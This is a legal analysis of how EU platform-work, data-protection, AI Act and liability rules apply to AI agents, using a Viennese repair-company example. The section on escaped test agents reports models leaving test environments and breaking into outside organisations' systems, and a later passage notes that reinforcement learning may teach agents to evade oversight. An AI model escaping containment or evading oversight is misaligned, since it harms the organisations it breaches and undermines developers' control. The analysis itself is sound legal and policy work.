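### When the agent comes from another firm

The repair company has these duties even though the software house built the agent and the AI company supplies the model. Under the preamble, the duties apply whether the platform manages the system itself or an outside firm processes the data on its behalf. The directive imposes no duties on either supplier, so the repair company has to use contracts to get what it needs from them.

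| The platform's duty | What it needs from its suppliers |
|---|---|
| Avoid the banned data uses | Technical limits on what the agent reads, infers and remembers |
| Explain the main parameters | An accurate description of how the agent ranks people and assigns work |
| Inform workers before changes | Notice before a new model or version goes live |
| Leave suspensions to a person | An agent that can recommend a suspension but cannot carry it out |
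| Explain and correct decisions | Logs of each decision and a way to reverse it |
| Stop a harmful system | The right to switch off the agent or one of its functions |

The GDPR requires the software house, as a processor, to assist the repair company, and from December 2027 the provider of a high-risk agent will have to supply instructions. Neither duty guarantees the repair company a warning before the AI company replaces its model. A firm with thirty engineers has little power to set terms with a large AI developer, but it is still responsible to its engineers if it cannot get the information.

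Article 3 of the directive covers intermediaries, such as subcontractors, that hire workers for a platform. It requires member states to give these workers the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform, where appropriate by making the platform and the intermediary jointly and severally liable. A software supplier is not an intermediary because it has no contract with the workers. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes subcontracting as a structural problem in German food delivery and supports a proposal from the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, to make platforms employ couriers directly.

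### What the directive adds

| | GDPR | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | All | All that use a high-risk AI system | Digital labour platforms |
| Decisions covered | Fully automated ones with serious effects | Those involving a listed use of AI | Those that an automated system makes or supports |
| Can an agent suspend a worker by itself? | In limited cases | Yes, subject to human oversight | No |
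| Reasons for a suspension | On request | On request | In writing, without a request |
| Compensation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starting date | May 2018 | December 2027 for most duties | When national law takes effect |

The directive's main addition to Article 22 of the GDPR is to cover decisions in which a person took part. A platform can avoid Article 22 by having an employee genuinely consider each suspension, but the directive still entitles the engineer to reasons and a review. The platform also cannot rely on the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. Data protection authorities can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

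The AI Act applies to factories as well as platforms, but it requires only that a person be able to oversee the agent and intervene. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that the Act also does not cover management software that does not count as AI. The directive covers even a simple rule that flags anyone with a rating below four.

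### Couriers in the other member states

According to Haász, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, and about ten other states had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska reports union warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law. Article 26 bars them from using the directive as a reason to do so.

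If a member state misses the deadline for transposing a directive, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, but this is slow. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers that it should have transposed by December 2021.

A courier in Berlin or Vienna cannot rely on the directive against a private platform until her country writes it into national law. She can use the GDPR to ask for her data, challenge a fully automated suspension and claim compensation. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August, more than three months before the directive's deadline, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that Uber drivers have also used access requests to defend their rights. Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study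 warning that the proposed GDPR amendments would weaken these rights for all workers.

National law may help too. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and Italian unions won a case against Deliveroo in Bologna under equality law. Now that the deadline has passed, a German judge interpreting existing law could take account of Article 10 when deciding whether a platform dismissed a courier fairly, but could not create a two-week review procedure.

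### Similar rules for all workers

The Commission has not yet proposed comparable rules for ordinary employers, but it is preparing a Quality Jobs Act and began the second round of consultation with unions and employers in July. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists management by algorithms among five priorities, to make automated decisions more transparent and protect employees from excessive monitoring. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that the proposal is expected on 15 December and that unions already want the Commission to rework the text.

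It is uncertain how much of this will be binding. The European Parliament's research service noted in July that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas (Pape, 2026, *Towards a quality jobs act*). The European Trade Union Confederation, in a statement carried by industriAll Europe, objected that the Commission often names non-legislative measures as options.

Many workers could benefit. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps" in the EU already used AI or algorithmic management. They want employers to remain responsible for software they buy, as platforms are, and suppliers to answer for flawed systems. The software house in Vienna would then have duties that the Platform Work Directive does not impose. Since 2021, a modest Spanish rule has entitled works councils at any company,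 platform or not, to know the parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions.

The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until December 2026 to transpose it. If the factory's engineers also had to wait five years, they would get their new rights at the end of 2031.

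## Losses that none of the five laws compensates

An engineer on a platform can claim the income that an unlawful suspension cost him, but few other people can recover lost money under the five laws. Suppose the Viennese booking agent orders 400 thermostats instead of 40, pays an invoice twice or promises a customer a free boiler. Nobody has suffered an injury, a data breach or discrimination, so whoever loses money has no claim under any of the five. Companies also have no product liability claim when an agent floods their building or deletes their records. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies when an agent breaks into someone's systems during a pre-release test.

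All these victims depend mainly on national law. Those who have a contract with one of the firms can sue under it. The others usually have to rely on fault-based liability, which means proving that somebody was careless or broke a rule.

### When an agent makes a bad bargain

The best-known ruling on an automated promise is Canadian. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything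 on its website and that customers need not check one page against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 plus interest and fees.

European courts do not have to follow a Canadian tribunal, but German contract law leads to much the same result. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a flight booked online by a customer who had typed "not yet known" as the second passenger's name. It held that a message to or from an automated booking system means what a person could reasonably take it to mean, however the system would process it. A German customer could therefore probably hold a repair company to the promise of a free boiler if the promise was believable, for example because her old boiler had failed within a year. She could not enforce the sale of a boiler for one euro if she had tricked the agent into agreeing to it.

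Companies can sometimes cancel a mistaken deal. In 2005 the same German court let an online shop cancel the sale of a laptop for €245 instead of €2,650, because an employee had entered the right price and software had garbled it on the way to the website. The buyer of 400 thermostats is in a weaker position. German law allows cancellation for a slip in expressing or transmitting a decision, but not for a decision made for bad reasons. If an agent misreads a stock list and then sends exactly the order it settled on, the mistake is in the decision itself.

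Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The trading platform reversed the deals, and the court held that this breached the contract. To decide whether one side had exploited a mistake, the court asked what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is little use for an agent, whose makers have no particular purchase in mind.

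The repair company can try to pass its loss on to the software house. Austrian law helps by requiring a firm that breaks a contract to prove that it was not at fault. But the terms of the contract often matter more. If the agent costs €6,000 a year and the contract limits liability to one year's fees, the repair company can recover at most €6,000 of an €80,000 loss. Some terms leave the whole loss with the customer, as JPMorgan's do. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers. German courts also review standard terms between companies and generally refuse to enforce an exclusion of liability for gross negligence, but an agent can make an expensive mistake without anyone being grossly negligent.

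Consumers who use their own shopping agents are somewhat better off. EU law gives them 14 days to cancel most online purchases, though not hotel bookings for fixed dates. Their bank must also refund payments they did not authorise. But if a customer has given her agent permission to pay, the bank will argue that she authorised whatever the agent bought. Her position is stronger if a prompt injection made the agent send money to a stranger, but she may still have to argue about how much authority she gave it.

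### When a bystander loses money

Suppose the Viennese agent handles a leak in a block of flats and mistakenly warns the ground-floor café to close because of escaping gas. The owner loses a day's takings, about €1,500. She has no contract with the repair company, and her loss is a pure economic loss.

German law would usually give her nothing. Section 823 of the civil code protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights against careless harm, but it does not cover purely financial loss. Austrian law is similar. The usual justification is that financial losses have no natural limit. For example, a careless driver who blocks a tunnel may delay thousands of people and be unable to pay them all.

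French law has no general rule of this kind. Under Article 1240 of the French civil code, anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, including financial damage. The café owner could claim compensation there if she proved that the repair company's carelessness caused her loss. French law also makes the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it causes, even if the keeper was not at fault, but it is uncertain whether an AI agent counts as a thing.

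Two German courts have treated a false statement produced by software as the firm's own. In the Kiel case of 2024, an automated information service had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets, and the court ordered the service to stop. In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally ordered the developer xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from spreading a false statement about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. These decisions do not seem to help her, because both concerned reputation, which German law protects separately, and the agent's gas warning did not damage the café's reputation.

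### When an agent damages a company's property or data

Companies have better claims when an agent damages something they own. In 1963 a German poultry farmer had his hens vaccinated against fowl pest, and more than 4,000 of them died because the vaccine contained live virus. The Federal Court of Justice held in 1968 that once the farmer had shown that a defective product had damaged his property, the manufacturer had to prove that it was not at fault. The farmer was running a business, so the ruling also helps a hotel if an agent floods its boiler room. The hotel must still prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the flood, and it cannot rely on the presumptions in the new product liability rules.

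This law is harder to apply to data. A court of appeal in Karlsruhe held in 1995 that deleting data can damage the disk that stores them. That helps a company that keeps its records on its own computers, but most agents work with records on rented servers, where the disk belongs to someone else. The company can sue the software house under their contract, subject to any limit on liability, but a claim against the model's developer, with which it has no contract, is uncertain. German courts have also reduced or refused compensation when a company kept no proper backups.

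### The agents that escaped from tests

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google reported in September that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems, according to Soares.

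Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and did not publicly pursue the company, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). A business that depends on good relations with AI developers may well prefer cooperating to suing. People whose personal data an escaped agent copies could claim under the GDPR, which has no exemption for testing AI.

The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)) and "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release (Article 2(8)). A commercial developer would struggle to rely on Article 2(6), since it would have to show that the model had no purpose except science. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns in its title against assuming that research is always exempt. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an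 article about medical AI, describes the boundary between laboratory research and real-world use as blurred.

Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle for the Commission. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that he thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Huxiu adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

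A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison gives a regulator good reason to care about escapes, but it does not identify the words in the Act that give the regulator power over them. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption for testing. However, the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned these break-ins.

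The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if the duties began only at release. The Act's preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even if a company uses them only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. Whether it does could decide the Hugging Face case, because the model with the broadest confirmed role in the incident was an internal research model, according to OpenAI's technical report.

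But a preamble cannot override an article, so the Commission still has to reconcile Article 55 with the exemption. It could require a developer with a model on the market to manage the risks of developing that model, while leaving models that never reach the market outside the Act. It would then matter which model did what. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was also involved. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for work before release would hardly protect OpenAI for Sol's part.

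### The Commission's inquiries

In August, the AI Office sent requests for information to more than 30 developers. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, it asked about outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot leave. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its AI scientific panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control.

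As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the answers. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU, because such effects would strengthen its argument about the EU market.

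The timing of the Hugging Face incident may also make a fine difficult. It happened in July, and the Commission has only been able to fine developers, by up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales, since 2 August. OpenAI's duties had applied for almost a year by then, but OpenAI could still object to a fine for conduct that came before the power to impose one. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company had still not reduced the risk after August.

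OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required this report but may not require reports of future incidents. If developers do not have to report an incident, its victims may never learn which company's agent was in their systems, which would leave them with nobody to sue.

### Product liability before release

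A manufacturer is not liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a business. A developer that uses an unreleased agent to do its accounts in Dublin has arguably put it into service. A developer that is only testing the agent has a better defence, especially if the test takes place in California.

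*Veedfald*, in which a hospital made a defective liquid for transplants, offers support to both sides. The Court of Justice said that it would interpret the manufacturer's defences narrowly, but also that the old directive did not cover uses against the producer's intention, for example before the manufacturing process was complete. That exclusion fits an escaped test agent fairly well. A claimant could reply that the developer chose to run the agent and give it a task, so nobody took an unfinished product out of the factory. The developer's argument seems stronger under the present text, and even if the claimant won this point, it would help only individuals who suffered the kinds of damage the directive lists.

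### Proving that a test was careless

A company whose systems a test agent enters can still sue under national fault-based law, but it would have to show that a careful developer would have prevented the escape. This will probably become easier, because after the reports of 2026 developers can no longer plausibly say that they did not foresee such incidents. OpenAI's published account of the Hugging Face incident also gives a claimant far more evidence than most victims have. According to Huxiu, staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue, which a claimant would present as carelessness.

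The first lawsuits have come from Americans. On 29 September, a public-interest law group, rather than Hugging Face, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group relies on California's computer crime law. It also cites a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The state of California also sued in November, and OpenAI complained that the lawsuit appeared to single it out, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

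European claimants could not easily copy the argument about computer crime, because hacking offences in Europe generally require intent and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the agent to enter Hugging Face's systems. Claimants would have to argue carelessness instead. In Germany, a company would also have to show that the agent had damaged its property or interfered with another protected right, and the cost of investigating a break-in may not meet that requirement.

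### Suing over a breach of the AI Act

German law makes an exception to its rule on pure economic loss when the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant against that kind of harm. The claimant can then recover the lost money. Austrian law has a similar exception.

EU product rules can give buyers a right to compensation for financial loss, as a case about diesel cars shows. German courts had long held that the rules on approving new car models did not protect buyers' finances. The Court of Justice disagreed in *Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21, 2023), and ruled that someone who buys a car with an illegal device for switching off emission controls must have a right to compensation from the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then set the damages at 5 to 15 per cent of the price.

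A claimant could make the same argument about the AI Act, but it would be harder to win. Car manufacturers give each buyer a certificate stating that the car meets the rules, and the Court of Justice relied on this direct link between manufacturer and buyer. The AI Act's stated aims are to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not people's finances. The rules on credit scoring might be an exception, since a biased score costs people money, but they do not apply until December 2027. The duties on systemic risk already apply, but because they protect the public at large, a German judge may decide that no individual company can sue over them. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

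### What the withdrawn directive would have changed

The AI Liability Directive would not have created new claims. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the directive's aim as stronger procedural protection for claimants without a contract.

The withdrawn proposal had two main tools, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* summarises. The first was access to evidence. If a high-risk AI system might have caused the damage, a court could have ordered the provider or user to disclose what it knew about the system. If the firm refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care.

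The second was a presumption of causation. Suppose the software house never tested the function that restarts boilers remotely, and the agent floods the hotel by restarting one. Under ordinary fault-based law, the hotel may have to prove that proper tests would have prevented the restart, which could be impossible. Under the directive, the hotel would have had to prove that the software house was careless, that the carelessness had probably influenced the agent and that the restart caused the flood. The court would then have presumed that the carelessness caused the restart, unless the software house disproved it. If the agent was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the court considered this causal link excessively difficult to prove.

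The effect on the examples would have been uneven:

| Who loses what | German law today | What the directive would have added |
|---|---|---|
| A repair company has to pay for 400 thermostats | Contract claim, up to any valid limit | Nothing, because it did not cover contract claims |
| A café closes after a false gas warning | Usually no claim | Nothing, because the loss still would not count |
| A hotel's boiler room floods | Claim, and the manufacturer must disprove fault | Easier proof of causation |
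| A company loses records on rented servers | Uncertain without a contract | Easier proof, if the court accepts the loss |
| A test agent enters a company's systems | Depends on what it damaged | Perhaps easier proof of causation, but probably no right to documents |

The last company would probably have had no right to documents because an unreleased general-purpose model is not a high-risk system. According to the European Parliament's page on the proposal, a September 2024 study for its research service recommended extending the directive to general-purpose models. The study also recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on liability for all software.

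### Is national law enough?

The Parliament's internal market committee rejected the directive by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Voss's own group, the centre-right EPP, was among those that opposed it.

The opponents are largely right where there is a contract. Courts have not let companies blame their software, fault is often presumed, and firms can negotiate who bears which loss. Small firms have little room to negotiate with a large AI company, but that is a problem with contract terms that the withdrawn directive would not have addressed.

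The café owner's case is also weaker than it looks, because German law would have left her with the loss even if a human gas fitter had carelessly given her the false warning. Her problem comes from a general rule about financial loss and has little to do with AI. An agent could, however, send the same warning to 500 cafés in an hour, which would make the total loss much larger but also make lawmakers' fear of unlimited liability more reasonable.

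National law is weakest on proof, and here the directive's supporters have the better argument. Without the directive, fault-based liability for AI is not harmonised across the EU, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out. Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). She had a point, since member states could have gone further than its text. But the withdrawal leaves existing national differences in place, so her objection is a better argument for a regulation than for having no EU law. When the Commission announced the withdrawal, it said it would consider another proposal or a different approach, according to IAPP. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have proposed a replacement.

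The case for a new law is strongest for harm caused during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that several members of the Parliament, including van Sparrentak, Benifei and Voss, see gaps in the protection of people and businesses when large companies run harmful experiments. The victims of such an experiment did not choose to use the agent and could not protect themselves by contract. The developer decided when to run the test and how to contain it, and can insure against the risk. These are the usual reasons for strict liability, and they apply even if the developer took every possible care.

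Van Sparrentak's idea of a liability act that extends to testing comes closest to compensating these losses, but the act would also have to list the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in among the losses it covers. Otherwise, a German court might still treat much of the victim's costs as pure economic loss. The other two proposals would do less, because reviving the old directive would still require claimants to prove fault, and Bertolini's proposal for strict liability covers only high-risk systems.

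## Where the duties pull against each other

Victims complain about gaps between the laws, while companies complain that obeying one law can mean breaking another. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, identifies nine areas where the AI Act and the GDPR overlap, from bias testing to enforcement, and finds tension and inconsistency in some of them.

The Court of Justice has set a strict test for a true conflict. In *Wind Tre* (2018), two Italian phone companies had sold SIM cards with voicemail and internet access already switched on, without properly telling customers about the charges. The Court held that telecoms law would displace the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices only if the two imposed incompatible obligations and left the companies no room for manoeuvre.

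Under this test, a prohibition does not conflict with a permission, because the firm can leave the permission unused. Nor do two laws conflict merely because obeying both is expensive or because it is unclear what one of them requires.

EU law has no general rule that ranks one regulation above another. In its summary of a consultation on the Digital Services Act, the EDPB (2026) reports that respondents welcomed its confirmation that this act and the GDPR rank equally and that authorities must read them compatibly. The AI Act does contain a priority rule. Under Article 2(7), in the amended text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, except through its own Article 4a on bias testing and Article 59 on supervised test environments.

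### Testing for bias with sensitive data

If the software house in Vienna wants to check whether its agent offers less work to engineers of Turkish origin, it needs to know which engineers those are. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits firms from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other traits. In *OT* (2022), the Court held that this includes data that reveals such a trait indirectly, so the firm cannot avoid the prohibition by guessing origin from surnames. Age and sex are not on the list, so a firm can test for bias on those grounds under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

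Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Paragraph 5 originally let them use sensitive data for this where strictly necessary. Graux and colleagues saw an "uneasy tension" because, in their view, paragraph 5 encouraged bias testing without creating a legal basis for it under the GDPR. A provider still needed one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. The most likely one was the exception for a substantial public interest, which depends on a law that sets the conditions.

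The Digital Omnibus replaced paragraph 5 with a new Article 4a. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the Omnibus is officially called, lawmakers state that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest, and they describe Article 4a as a legal basis that complies with the GDPR's exception. It also covers deployers, and AI systems and models that are not high-risk. All three firms in the Viennese example can therefore use it, and they don't have to wait until the high-risk duties begin. They must meet strict conditions:

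- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the test.
- The firm restricts reuse of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation and controls who has access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their storage period ends.
- The firm records why it needed the data.

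In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the EDPS had supported the wider scope of the Commission's draft in principle but opposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". They wanted firms to use sensitive data outside high-risk systems only where the possible harm from bias was serious enough, and they asked for examples. They also found it unclear whether the draft allowed or required such testing. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, insisted that data protection authorities keep a central role, according to *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation* (2026), a statement on the website of the Maltese authority, the IDPC.

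The authorities got much of what they wanted. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored the strict test. The final text creates no testing obligation beyond the duties on providers of high-risk systems. The preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

From December 2027, the software house will have to look for bias in its high-risk agent. That duty might have conflicted with the limits on using sensitive data, but Article 4a now allows the company to use such data if nothing else works. The repair company never faced this conflict, because equality law makes it liable for discrimination but does not require it to test for bias.

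The ban on sharing the data is likely to cause trouble because the repair company knows the engineers, but the software house knows how to test the agent. Under the GDPR, a processor is not a "third party", but Article 4a uses the broader phrase "other parties". If that phrase includes processors, the repair company would have to do the testing itself. The joint guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB should cover bias detection. IAPP quotes Stephan Geering, an AI and privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, as saying of the Omnibus that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

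*AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides, describes a further proposal, an exemption for "residual" sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. This would mainly help developers whose training data contain sensitive details they did not mean to collect, and would do less for an employer that needs to collect such details deliberately.

### Equal treatment on platforms

The repair company has a harder problem because it is also a digital labour platform. The Platform Work Directive requires it to evaluate regularly whether its automated systems treat workers equally, but Article 7 forbids it to use those systems to infer anyone's ethnic origin. So it must check whether engineers of Turkish origin get a fair share of the work without letting the agent infer which engineers they are.

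The exception in Article 4a probably does not lift the ban on inferring workers' traits in Article 7. Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows other EU laws to give workers better protection, and Article 7 does so. Similarly, the EDPB considers that the Digital Services Act's ban on using sensitive data to target advertisements applies even if an online platform has a valid exception under the GDPR.

The repair company could instead ask the engineers to state their ethnic origin in a survey. Nobody would then have to infer it, and Article 4a could supply the legal basis. But engineers who depend on the company for work may not want to answer. The company could also argue that Article 7 covers only the systems that manage workers, so an analyst is allowed to run a separate bias test on exported records. This argument is less safe, because Article 7(3) extends the ban to any automated system that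 supports decisions affecting workers, and the test may well lead to such a decision.

Testing with invented people carries the least legal risk. The company can run a copy of the agent on 200 fictional engineers who differ only in their names, then count the jobs each group receives. The test uses no real engineer's data, so neither Article 7 nor the GDPR's restriction prevents it.

However, a test with fictional engineers can miss bias that comes from customers. If customers give lower ratings to engineers of Turkish origin and the agent assigns work by rating, those engineers will get fewer jobs. The fictional engineers have no ratings from real customers, so the test would not reveal this.

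This is the closest of the five cases to a true conflict. The directive does not prescribe a method for the evaluation, so the repair company can obey both rules, but it may have to use a weaker test. Member states can do little to help when they transpose the directive, because Article 28 lets them adopt more specific data protection rules for the evaluation but not for the ban in Article 7.

### Keeping logs and deleting them

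The logs of an agent's conversations and actions may be the best evidence of why it caused harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, Article 12 will require high-risk agents to record events automatically, and providers and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A product liability claim can arrive much later, but the GDPR allows firms to keep personal data only as long as they need it, and in many cases people can have their data erased.

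The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply if data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where EU law requires a firm to keep the data. A firm that keeps properly limited logs for six months can therefore comply with both laws.

The repair company cannot yet use the AI Act as a reason to refuse a customer's request to erase her conversation about the boiler, because the duty to keep logs has not begun. But the GDPR allows the company to keep data that are necessary for legal claims, which clearly covers the conversation if she burned her hand after following the agent's advice.

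It is much harder to justify keeping every customer's conversations for ten years in case one of them sues. In *Digi* (2022), a Hungarian internet provider copied customer data into a test database while fixing a fault, then failed to delete the copy. A hacker gained access to it more than a year later. The Court held that the company could not keep the copy for longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors.

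Claimants will sue the software house as the agent's manufacturer, but it usually holds the logs as the repair company's processor. When the contract between the two companies ends, the repair company can tell the software house to delete the logs. The software house must do so unless a law requires it to keep them, and it may lose the evidence that its agent was safe.

These duties are still compatible. The Product Liability Directive does not require a manufacturer to keep logs, and a court can order it to disclose only evidence at its disposal. Lawful deletion should therefore not trigger the presumption against a defendant that withholds evidence. But a judge is likely to be suspicious if the software house deletes a conversation after learning of an injury.

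Graux and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a firm cannot selectively erase stored prompts without damaging the integrity of the system. They also point out that nobody has a workable method for removing one person's data from a trained model, but that problem mostly concerns developers and has little to do with logs. An integrator can design its logs so that it can delete a customer's name and address without losing the record of what the agent did.

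The firm could reasonably keep full logs for six months and then retain only the agent's version, its instructions, the tools it used and the result. It would keep the full record for longer if a customer reported an injury or an engineer challenged a suspension. However, a conversation may identify someone even without a name, and a shortened record may leave out the exact advice that caused an injury. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR specifies how long the firm may keep logs after the first six months.

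### When a person has to be involved

The AI Act, the GDPR and the Platform Work Directive all provide for human involvement, but at different moments and for different purposes.

| Law | When a person acts | What the person must be able to do | Who arranges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for high-risk agents | While the agent is in use | Understand its limits, notice errors, override it and stop it | The integrator designs it and the deployer supplies trained staff |
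| GDPR, for decisions with serious effects | Before the decision, or after a fully automated one if the affected person asks | Consider the case and change the result | The controller |
| Platform Work Directive, for suspensions and similar decisions | Before the decision takes effect | Make the decision | The platform |

These rules add to one another, so no rule is needed to decide which one takes priority. The preamble to the Platform Work Directive describes the requirement for a human decision as an addition to the GDPR's safeguards. A platform can satisfy all three laws by following the strictest rule at each stage.

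The Viennese agent that suspended the engineer's account should have passed the complaint to a trained employee with authority to reject it, and taken no action itself. The employee would read the complaint and the engineer's side of the story, and decide before any suspension took effect. The company would give the engineer written reasons and, if he objected, ideally have a different employee review the case. The software house would have to supply an agent that shows the original documents as well as its own summary.

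This arrangement works only if the employee really makes the decision. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues also often followed strongly biased recommendations.

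People do not always defer to software. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no general tendency among Dutch participants to follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. The low rate of disagreement in Poland does not prove that human decisions are a formality, because staff would also rarely change the results of a very good system.

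Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, so an employer could ask employees to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that measures of this kind reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, although participants disliked the measures that worked best. An employer could also include a few cases with deliberate mistakes and count how many its employees catch.

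Agents are also harder to oversee because a person can check only what the agent reveals. An employee who sees a recommendation to suspend someone may not see the 40 steps that led to it. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, may also teach an agent to evade oversight.

The repair company's main burden is the cost of staff. No law sets how long an employee must spend on a case, or how many wrong recommendations an employee may miss before the decision no longer counts as human. Courts will have to settle that, probably in disputes over suspensions.

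### Safety updates and new assessments

Suppose the software house discovers in 2028 that its agent sometimes tells customers to relight a leaking boiler. Product liability law gives it a strong reason to act quickly, because it can be liable for failing to provide a needed update. But the best fix may be to replace the language model. If that counts as a substantial modification of a high-risk agent, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment before the new version goes on the market.

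Neither law takes priority. Article 2(9) of the AI Act leaves EU rules on consumer protection and product safety in place, so the software house has to manage both the assessment and its own liability. It can usually do both without much delay, because the provider carries out the assessment itself for most uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and worker management.

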